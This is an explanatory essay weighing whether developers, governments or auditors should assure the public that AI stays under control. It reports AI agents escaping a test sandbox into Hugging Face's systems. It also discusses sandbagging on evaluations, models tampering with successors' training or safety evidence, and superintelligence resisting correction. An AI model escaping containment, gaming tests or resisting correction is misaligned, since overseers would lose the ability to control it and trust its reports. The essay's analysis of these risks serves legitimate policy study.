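# Who should assure the public that AI will not come out of control: developers or governments?

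## What would an assurance that AI will stay under control say?

Who should assure the public that artificial intelligence (AI) will stay under human control is an open question in AI governance. The main candidates are developers (the companies that train AI models), governments, and independent auditors who check developers' claims. The question became pressing in 2026. In July, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic and Meta then reported breaches of their own, according to *Are we losing control of AI?*, a Straits Times explainer from September 2026. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that on 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on their own industry's work, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a global pact to keep humans in control. The companies that know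 these systems best are now among those warning that control could fail. Whether they or anyone else can honestly assure the public of this control depends first on what the assurance would say.

A model is a computer program that has learned from data how to perform tasks such as writing text or code. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools to run code, open web pages, change files and hand work to other agents, often with little human supervision. A person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may have acted before anyone reads the log of its actions. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A safeguard is a measure that keeps an AI system from causing harm, such as a program that watches an agent's actions, a limit on the files it may open,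 or a sandbox, which is a sealed-off computing environment. In July, OpenAI was evaluating its advanced models as agents inside a sandbox when the agents got out through a flaw in another company's software.

### From overstepping to irreversible loss

The closest thing to a common definition of loss of control comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review on which nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised. It defines loss of control as one or more AI systems acting outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Control means the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including the ability to adjust or halt it. The review's glossary instead says there is "no clear path to regaining control". Suppose a government knew exactly how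 to stop a runaway system, by cutting the power to a whole region's data centres, but doing so would be enormously expensive. That would be a loss of control under the first wording but arguably not under the glossary's, so the first is the safer standard to hold anyone to.

Much of what people call loss of control falls well short of this. In the mildest cases, an agent tries something its operator has forbidden and a safeguard stops it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a technical paper on autonomous agents, excludes such cases and requires an observable effect on the outside world. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting loss of control from open sources, uses a broader definition, so a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically qualifies. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for that study called the term "poorly defined to date", which seems fair.

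A control incident, in which an AI system acts outside its authorised scope but people can still stop it, ranks higher. The Hugging Face breach in July was one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a broader definition of loss of control from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which includes any system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. On a plain reading, the breach meets that definition but not the one in the International AI Safety Report. An executive who announced in August that no loss of control had occurred would therefore have been right under the report's definition and wrong under the bill's, even if everyone agreed on the facts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a third definition, under which control is lost when developers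 can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and this can happen before any breach.

Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classify loss-of-control events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). At the low end, "deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily and that stays below the economic threshold US security agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example. The boundaries between these categories are meant to aid intuition and are not exact.

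The sentence "AI will not come out of control" means different things at different points in this range. Applied to deviations, it means that no agent will exceed its instructions, which the breaches of 2026 have already disproved. Applied to bounded loss, it also means that if a system escapes control, somebody can recover it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes what recovery might take. For accidents, such as agents that interact faster than people can supervise them, it proposes automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. Against a system that actively resists, the measures escalate from closer monitoring and isolation, through denying it computing infrastructure, to shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic side effects. A developer can install a kill switch in its own data centre but has no authority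 to black out a region, so an assurance at this level must involve a government.

If a promise to prevent irreversible loss of control fails, there may be nobody left who can hold the promiser to it, and years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that a more capable system will not cause one. Gruetzemacher therefore plans no response for cases in which regaining control is impossible (not all of which would end in extinction) and focuses on making such cases recoverable in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs on a scale that ends at Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work, and considers a gradual loss more likely than a sudden one. If that is right, an assurance holds only for a limited time, and somebody has to renew it as the warning signs change.

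Besides severity, the sentence leaves open what kind of loss of control it covers and whose control is at stake. Bengio and colleagues deal mainly with active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. They distinguish it from passive loss, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. A system that obeyed every instruction could still contribute to passive loss. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and concludes that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. For example, a developer might be able to halt its agents at any moment, while the owner of a server those agents have entered can do very little. Under this definition, people can also lose control to AI disruption without any AI system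 gaining it. The definition is too broad to serve as a test, since a good deal of ordinary disruption would count, but it does show that a phrase like "humans stay in control" leaves out which humans are meant and what they control.

### Assurance, reassurance and guarantee

A public assurance is a statement to the public that a risk is under control, backed by evidence that someone can check. A reassurance is a statement meant to calm people, whether or not such evidence exists. The glossary of the International AI Safety Report has entries for audits, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and risk thresholds, but not for assurance or reassurance, and in ordinary speech people often don't distinguish them. The same sentence can be an assurance from one speaker and a reassurance from another. A reassurance may be true, but the listener has no way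 of telling. An honest assurance may not calm anyone if the risk it reports is higher than people had supposed.

A guarantee goes further than either, because it promises that the bad outcome will not happen at all. Anthropic's chief executive rules this out. "[W]e can never reduce risks to precisely zero", writes Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though with the right choices "we can make them very small". Amodei leads a company that sells the technology, and the second half of that thought is as much in Anthropic's interest as the first half is candid. It is also not yet an assurance. It would become one if it came with a figure for "very small" and a way for someone else to test the figure. (A shop's guarantee is a humbler thing, a promise to repair or refund. For the worst outcomes here, nobody could pay out.)

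The statement that OpenAI published on 30 November 2026 contains a promise of the broad kind. The company's core belief, it says, is that AI should "ensure that people remain in control of the future". Few would object, and it is hard to name an observation that would show the promise broken. The statement does become more specific further on. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, and proposes to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It gives no figure for any threshold. A developer that wanted to turn the promise into a claim that could fail might write something like this, in which the model, the dates and the numbers are all invented:

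> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, Model M, working as a coding agent inside our own network, will make no change to any computer outside that network without an operator's permission. We put the chance of any unauthorized change in that period at below 1 in 100. An outside auditor holds the complete log of the agent's actions and permissions. If such a change occurs, we will publish the fact within 72 hours and withdraw the agent from this work until the auditor confirms that we have fixed the cause.

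Each part of the assurance rules out an excuse. If it didn't name the model, a developer could defend it by pointing to last year's safer product. If it didn't specify the use, the developer could cite a laboratory test that resembles nothing its customers do. The stated period keeps the claim from remaining in force after its evidence is out of date, and the final sentence sets a consequence for being wrong.

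The definition of failure needs the most care, and *The Missing Boundary* offers a useful one. Let $a_t$ be the action an agent takes at time $t$, when its surroundings are in state $s_t$. Control fails if the action lies outside the set the operator has authorised, $a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$, it changes something that an outsider can observe, $\Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset$, and no safeguard interrupts the change. An auditor can check all three conditions from records of the machines and permissions, without asking the model what it was trying to do. However, the definition has two weaknesses. The operator writes the list of authorised actions, so a developer could keep its promise by authorising nearly everything. The definition also leaves out blocked attempts, so a model that tried to escape every day would have a perfect record if a safeguard stopped it each time.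 The public would presumably want to know about such a model, so the assurance needs a second claim, about attempts.

The public would also learn much more about the stated probability from a breach than from six months without one, although a single breach would not strictly disprove "below 1 in 100". Suppose a sceptic had put the chance of a breach in that period at 1 in 2. A breach is fifty times as likely on the sceptic's estimate as on a figure of 1 in 100 (0.5 against 0.01), but six months without a breach are only about twice as likely on the developer's figure as on the sceptic's (0.99 against 0.5).

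The rewritten claim is narrower than the question people ask, which is whether AI will stay under control. It covers one model, in one job, until June. More such claims from the same developer would help, but they would not cover its competitors' models or stolen copies. Only a body that can see what all developers are doing could make the broader claim, and such a body may not exist yet.

### Four tasks, and who might do them

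Assuring the public that AI will stay under control involves at least four separate jobs, but the debate over whether developers or governments should do it often treats them as one.

Producing the evidence for an assurance means running evaluations, keeping logs and recording incidents. The developer starts with an advantage because it has the model, the computers and the staff. According to Bengio and colleagues, a loss of control requires a system to have the necessary capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Evidence against any one of these conditions would support an assurance. Some evidence stays valid longer than other evidence. Proof that a model is incapable of something holds until a more capable model replaces it, and proof that it has no internet access holds until someone connects it.

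Checking the evidence is a separate task that requires access to the logs and models, the skill to interpret them, and the freedom to report an unwelcome result. An independent auditor or a public testing institute (a government body that tests AI models) could do it. But governments also have a stake in the result. OpenAI notes in its statement that countries increasingly regard the most capable systems as vital to their security and competitiveness, and a state that wants its own industry to win has a reason to judge that industry's models favorably.

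Someone must then decide how much risk is acceptable. No evaluation can determine whether the limit in the invented claim should be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, because that depends on what the benefits are worth, who receives them and who would bear the harm. The glossary of the International AI Safety Report defines risk tolerance as the level of risk that an individual or organisation is willing to take on. That definition suits a company risking its own money, but it fits badly when everyone else is at risk too. OpenAI seems to concede the point, at least for the largest version of the question, when it says that "society must answer" how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The statement does not specify how society would do so.

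The remaining task, telling the public, is the least discussed. Amodei's proposals, as VandeHei and Allen summarise them, include mandatory risk assessments, audits and evaluators placed inside the companies, and a government power to block the training or release of a model. The assessments produce evidence, the audits and evaluators check it, and the blocking power enforces a decision about acceptable risk. None of these proposals determines who speaks to the public, or in what words.

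A developer that did all four jobs would be judging its own work against a standard it had chosen. Dividing the jobs has risks too, because something can be lost at each handover. The auditor may confirm that the logs are genuine without asking whether they recorded the right things. A minister may be told "below 1 in 100, for this model, in this use, until June" and then tell the evening news that the technology is safe. Even if everyone earlier in the chain did their job properly, the public would then hear a reassurance, without the figure and limits that made the original statement an assurance.

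## Who says developers should give it, and who says governments?

In the autumn of 2026, people arguing over AI gave five main answers to who should assure the public. Some said developers should, some said governments should, and some said both should while outsiders check their work. Others held that nobody can honestly give such an assurance yet, or that the public is mistaken to ask for one. Most were arguing about regulation and never used the word "assurance", so one has to infer who they thought should speak to the public from who they thought should decide. Some people also changed their answer within weeks.

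### Developers know the systems and pay for failures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a business conference in San Francisco on 15 September that the world is "right to be afraid" but "should trust that we are going to do the right thing", according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI boss says world 'right to be afraid'*. He was confident that the industry would keep safety well ahead of capability, and said that companies would slow down or stop if they couldn't. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips developers use to train their models, told the same conference that safety is an engineering problem and needs no new laws. He said a company that feels it is not in control should pause. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta then wrote that companies already have reason to be careful, because they can be held liable for harm and because a laboratory that neglects alignment (getting AI systems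 to behave as intended) will fall behind.

David Sacks makes a stronger version of the argument, because his doesn't depend on trusting the executives' character. Sacks was the White House's AI adviser until March and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In a post of 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length, he told Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. Their two companies set the frontier, he said, so they needed nobody's permission. He thought self-interest would push them the same way, because a truly damaging cyberattack using their products would expose them to huge claims, and customers want reliability after the Hugging Face breach. The company running a training run can also stop it faster than anyone in Washington can.

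Sacks regards binding rules as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, or rules favour established firms. He has made this charge against Anthropic since October 2025, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported. In August 2026 he predicted that testing before release would become "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where motorists queue for licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). His most specific argument, quoted by VandeHei and Allen on 30 November, is that compliance costs are fixed, so a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb them but businesses that make many small custom models cannot. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had answered the earlier charge by saying that simple rules could include thresholds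 to protect startups. That is a fair reply, but the protection would depend heavily on where legislators set the threshold and whether they raise it as computing gets cheaper.

The appeal to liability has a weakness unrelated to capture, which is that shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth. Any harm beyond that costs them nothing. Suppose a firm worth \$1 trillion has a model that might do \$20 trillion of damage. A safeguard that cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worth \$200 billion to the public (0.01 × \$20 trillion) but only \$10 billion to the owners (0.01 × \$1 trillion). If the safeguard costs \$50 billion, the owners will turn it down, although the public would want them to buy it.

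Competition weakens the incentive further. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. Sacks urges the two leading developers to agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column otherwise sympathetic to Sacks, points out that rivals who discuss how fast each will move may break American antitrust law. Sacks rejects the antitrust exemption that might make such an agreement lawful.

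Sacks also told the two chief executives, "I don't see what you see in the lab." The public doesn't see it either, so Altman's statement, however sincere, was a reassurance.

### Governments can bind every firm and answer to voters

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes his own warnings but would not let him shape the rules. Karpf writes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slowdown, and that every part of his plan would benefit the company. Karpf adds that Anthropic could revise any voluntary scheme that got in its way. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, on threat of heavy fines.

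Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, draws the same lesson from social media. Meta began setting up oversight of itself around 2018, and almost a decade later jury trials revealed that it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. Khan wants officials to enforce existing laws against AI executives over the breaches of 2026, and wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and a break-up of the largest AI companies. She is less fair to Amodei when she says his plan would let the companies police themselves. His September essay called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to slow the pace, in a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes and attacks.

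The argument from democratic legitimacy would hold even if every developer were honest and competent. A loss of control would harm people who never agreed to the risk and can't escape it by declining to use the product. They can't consent individually, so somebody has to decide for all of them. Voters can remove a government that decides badly, but not a company's board. Khan says that a democracy must not surrender the course of such technologies to "a handful of private actors". TVN24's *Szef giganta stawia sprawę jasno* reports that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, both told a Washington conference in September that a few very rich men should not be left to decide about AI, though the two agree on little else.

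This shows that a government has the better claim to decide, but existing governments may not speak honestly. Khan concedes that money in politics stops popular bills from passing, that judges go easy on corporate lawbreaking, and that the Trump administration has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests. According to LBC's *'You can trust us', Open AI boss Sam Altman insists*, the president wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Sacks fears overreach instead. He predicts a federal department that must approve every frontier model and uses that power to suppress opinions it dislikes.

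Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which sets out that prediction, also describes a case in which the government did act. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. It could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The case supports the claim that governments can bind a company quickly, but it is weak evidence that they would assure the public, because an order without reasons gives people no way to judge whether the danger was real or has passed.

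A formal process might fix some of these problems. In the autumn, Senate negotiators from both parties were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. Officials would presumably have to defend their reasons there. Khan responds to the wider complaint about broken institutions by arguing that it would be worse to hand control to the executives whose haste caused the problem.

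### Both, with outsiders who check

Amodei wants companies to keep doing the safety work, outsiders to check it and governments to make the final decisions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had already asked for mandatory testing in June, before the summer's breaches. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September, argues that commercial rivalry worsens AI's risks and that capability has begun to advance faster than safety. It proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The evaluators come first because no company will hold back for long if it can't tell whether the others are doing so. Within a day, Altman also committed to admitting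 outside evaluators.

Part 2, published on 30 November, turns the plan into five principles for an American law on frontier companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, lists them in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and they disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies, or private bodies that they license, test models and audit companies for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government may block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
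3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access close to an employee's.
4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency may lengthen the wait.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and blocks models that pass a threshold without meeting them.

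The waiting period targets full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with no people involved. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei comparing it to a control rod, the device that slows a nuclear reaction. The capability thresholds would give an agency more power than anything else on the list, because the agency could stop a model without showing that it posed an imminent danger. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds.

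Amodei also rejects the position Altman took in September. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Meanwhile, Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. It is also trying a waiting period of its own, which lasts 14 days according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for the law. He calls these measures experiments and has not made them permanent commitments.

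Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei says he will make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

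Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours much stricter limits, worries in his newsletter thezvi that companies could satisfy such a law only on paper. He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another as its real policy. Sacks thinks the same plan would crush small firms. Both complaints could be right, since a law might burden startups with paperwork while leaving the largest companies free to do much as they like.

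The statement that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published on the same day as Part 2 has a similar aim but no enforcer. It proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. At the first capability threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman don't say who would receive this demonstration, who could reject it, or what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway. They accept that applying the standards will take "some degree of judgment" but don't say whose. They also call human control a commitment that every laboratory should be willing to make, which sounds more like a voluntary pledge than a law.

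OpenAI had been more definite on 9 September, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national regulation, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. Six days later Altman asked the world to trust the industry. The three statements don't strictly contradict one another, but they don't make clear which body OpenAI thinks should answer to the public.

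### Nobody can honestly give it yet

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and said that the industry was "gambling with our lives". He put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the decade at 10%. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10% for the following ten years. Malone News, a strongly partisan source, reports that Hubinger also acknowledged that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop one. If the report is accurate, Hubinger's acknowledgment matters more than Coxon's resignation, because Coxon had spent at most four months at Anthropic and Hubinger runs the research that an assurance about superintelligence would have to depend on.

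Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the general argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train an AI system rather than write its aims into it line by line, so they cannot know what it will pursue once it is far more capable than they are. A superintelligence whose aims were even slightly wrong would have a reason to resist correction and would probably be able to. Tests on weaker systems can't show that a superintelligence would be safe, because the first real test would come when the system could already overpower humanity, and humanity would not get a second attempt.

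Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor officials can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They say that government approval of individual models would therefore let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, and would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Casar describes the aim as a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", which is a different test. The bill would ban a system that surpassed people intellectually even if people could control it. Once the pause ended, it would permit a large group of less intelligent agents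 even if people could not control them.

Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since the answer would show how much of his objection is about China. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, or would notice if it couldn't.

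The extinction figures also deserve caution. TVN24 reports that, according to the BBC, several executives and experts who endorsed Coxon's warning did not explain how they had reached their conclusions. But the fourth position can hold without those figures, just as a person can refuse to certify a bridge because nobody has done the calculations, without knowing how likely it is to fall. Even under a ban, governments would have to assure the public that no one was secretly building the forbidden systems.

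### The demand is misplaced

Some people dismiss the fear or think it is exaggerated. Trump called it a "hoax" in September. Sacks had said in May 2025 that a loss of control was a legitimate worry, but that people were exaggerating it far beyond the evidence. The Malone News editorial argues that panic helps the largest companies obtain rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. That may be so, but companies could profit from the warning even if it is true.

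Huang went further than any of them when he told CBS News that there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) points out that developers themselves do not claim zero. They publish risk estimates and capability thresholds, which make sense only if the risk is uncertain. Huang's figure amounts to a guarantee, so he in effect gave the public an assurance that he thinks it doesn't need, on behalf of companies that buy his chips. In the same interview, he said that the industry should go "as fast as we can" but never ship products before they are ready (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). A rule about shipping would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test.

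The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much more careful case in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while remaining tools. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, because adoption is slow and organisations will decide where to use it. They expect controlling AI systems to become a growing part of people's work, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. They therefore think policy should reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to failures. Drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence, they argue, would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for instance by increasing inequality.

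On this view, it makes little sense to ask one party for a promise about AI in general. Nobody makes such a promise about electricity, where utilities, appliance makers and electricians are each responsible for their own part.

An obvious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that the agents of 2026 crossed from one organisation into another, so the owner of the damaged system had not chosen to run them. They could reply that this was an ordinary security failure. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, allows that the breaches may reflect "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence", and better security would help whichever explanation is right. A harder problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to the alternatives. People who ask for an assurance about loss of control are worried about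 an unlikely disaster, and a forecast of the median provides very little information about that risk.

### Where the five positions part

Much of the disagreement depends on what outsiders can verify. If evaluators with good access can establish that a system is under control, Altman's request for trust is much weaker, because the public could have something better than trust. If they can't, a government that licenses models is hardly better able than the developer to assure the public, and Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger case about the most capable systems. Amodei's plan requires verification to be possible now, or at least to improve during his waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thinks such periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

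Each side also accuses the other of a conflict of interest, usually with some justification. It isn't clear that Amodei's warnings cost Anthropic anything, since its shares rose about 9% on the day he announced the delay and published Part 2. That weakens the usual reason for giving extra weight to a company's warning about its own product, which is that the warning goes against the company's interest. Nvidia earns more if everyone builds faster, and the Trump administration wants American companies to beat Chinese ones. The movement for stricter rules has financial ties to the industry too. Townhall reports that groups that spread Coxon's warning received funding traceable to investors in Anthropic.

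Competence is easier to transfer than interest. Developers have it today, partly because they pay for it. Karpf mentions advertised salaries of around \$400,000 for entry-level staff at Anthropic, and any agency or auditor wanting to match the company's knowledge would have to compete for the same people. A government could match that knowledge with enough money and legal access. Khan's examples of nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals suggest that states can learn to regulate difficult technologies, though perhaps not as fast as AI is changing.

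More money would not settle who has the right to accept a risk for other people. Hubinger is free to accept a chance of disaster above 10% for himself, but his employer's decisions expose everybody else to it. Khan and Sanders would give the choice to American democracy, which has a far better claim to it than a company does. That claim is still incomplete, because most of the people whom a loss of control would endanger do not vote in the United States. Amodei proposes coordination among democracies and talks with China, whose state-run *Global Times* called his September essay an attempt to preserve American hegemony. In these proposals, he does not say how anyone in the remaining countries would agree to the risk or refuse it.

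## How do developers judge their own models?

Altman is asking the world to trust work at OpenAI that it mostly can't see. Before a developer uses or sells a new model, it sets capability thresholds, tests the model against them, chooses safeguards, decides whether to go ahead, and publishes some account of the result. The rules usually form a safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. Outsiders can read the framework beforehand and the account afterwards, but they depend on the company to tell them what happened in between.

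### From threshold to publication

Developers set their own thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety framework, propose any change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a log of every version since 2023, so outsiders can at least see when a threshold changes.

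Measuring a model against a threshold is harder. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures for perplexity, its preferred yardstick, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more capable without getting closer to a perplexity limit.

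The developer's staff also choose the tests and decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. A half-hearted test makes a model look less capable, and so safer, than it is. Anthropic (2026) lists a lapse from its policy's first year, when some evaluations left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was low. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

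Outsiders see the results that a developer reports, sometimes very quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at the Critical level. But the public had no way to rerun the evaluations, and it can't easily establish even who does them. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) describes a dispute over whether, in July, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, as the *Financial Times* reported. OpenAI says the team remains.

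The test results determine which safeguards the framework requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model at the High level, and during development as well for a model at the Critical level. The developer also interprets these rules. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached the High level for cybersecurity. Critics said that OpenAI had failed to apply the required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). OpenAI replied that the rule applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown that it could.

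After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI cut its training clusters off from the internet and began using teams of its strongest models to try to break out of them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which increased the computing they needed by about 20%. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped, which outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of finding out.

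The people who decide whether to proceed also answer for the company's revenue. Anthropic's experts draft a risk assessment and colleagues criticise it, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" on whether it is adequate and what happens next. The board and the trust receive the report afterwards. Their approval is required only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI wrote in November that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. It also wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether all of them are.

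Developers' safety policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities arrive before the safeguards do, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy contained such a commitment, but since February 2026 the company's promises to delay have depended on what its competitors are doing.

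Outsiders don't hear the internal objections to any of these decisions, although Anthropic gives its unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and does not contractually bar staff from raising safety concerns in public.

The developer then releases the model with a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that only its staff use. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Its staff might therefore use such a model for weeks before the public hears of it. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if the trust asks for a review, or if a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and redactions keep readers from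 judging the report's conclusions.

### Three companies, three alarm levels

Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. For now, the main worry is that models used inside AI companies could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic thinks any developer with such a system should make "a strong argument" that the system will not commit this sabotage. The company expects to meet that standard but won't guarantee it, because future models may be able to detect and manipulate tests.

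OpenAI's framework treats the dangers closest to loss of control more tentatively. Self-improvement is a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards. According to The Decoder, autonomous replication, bypassing safety mechanisms, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) are only Research Categories, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, does list loss of control as a risk.

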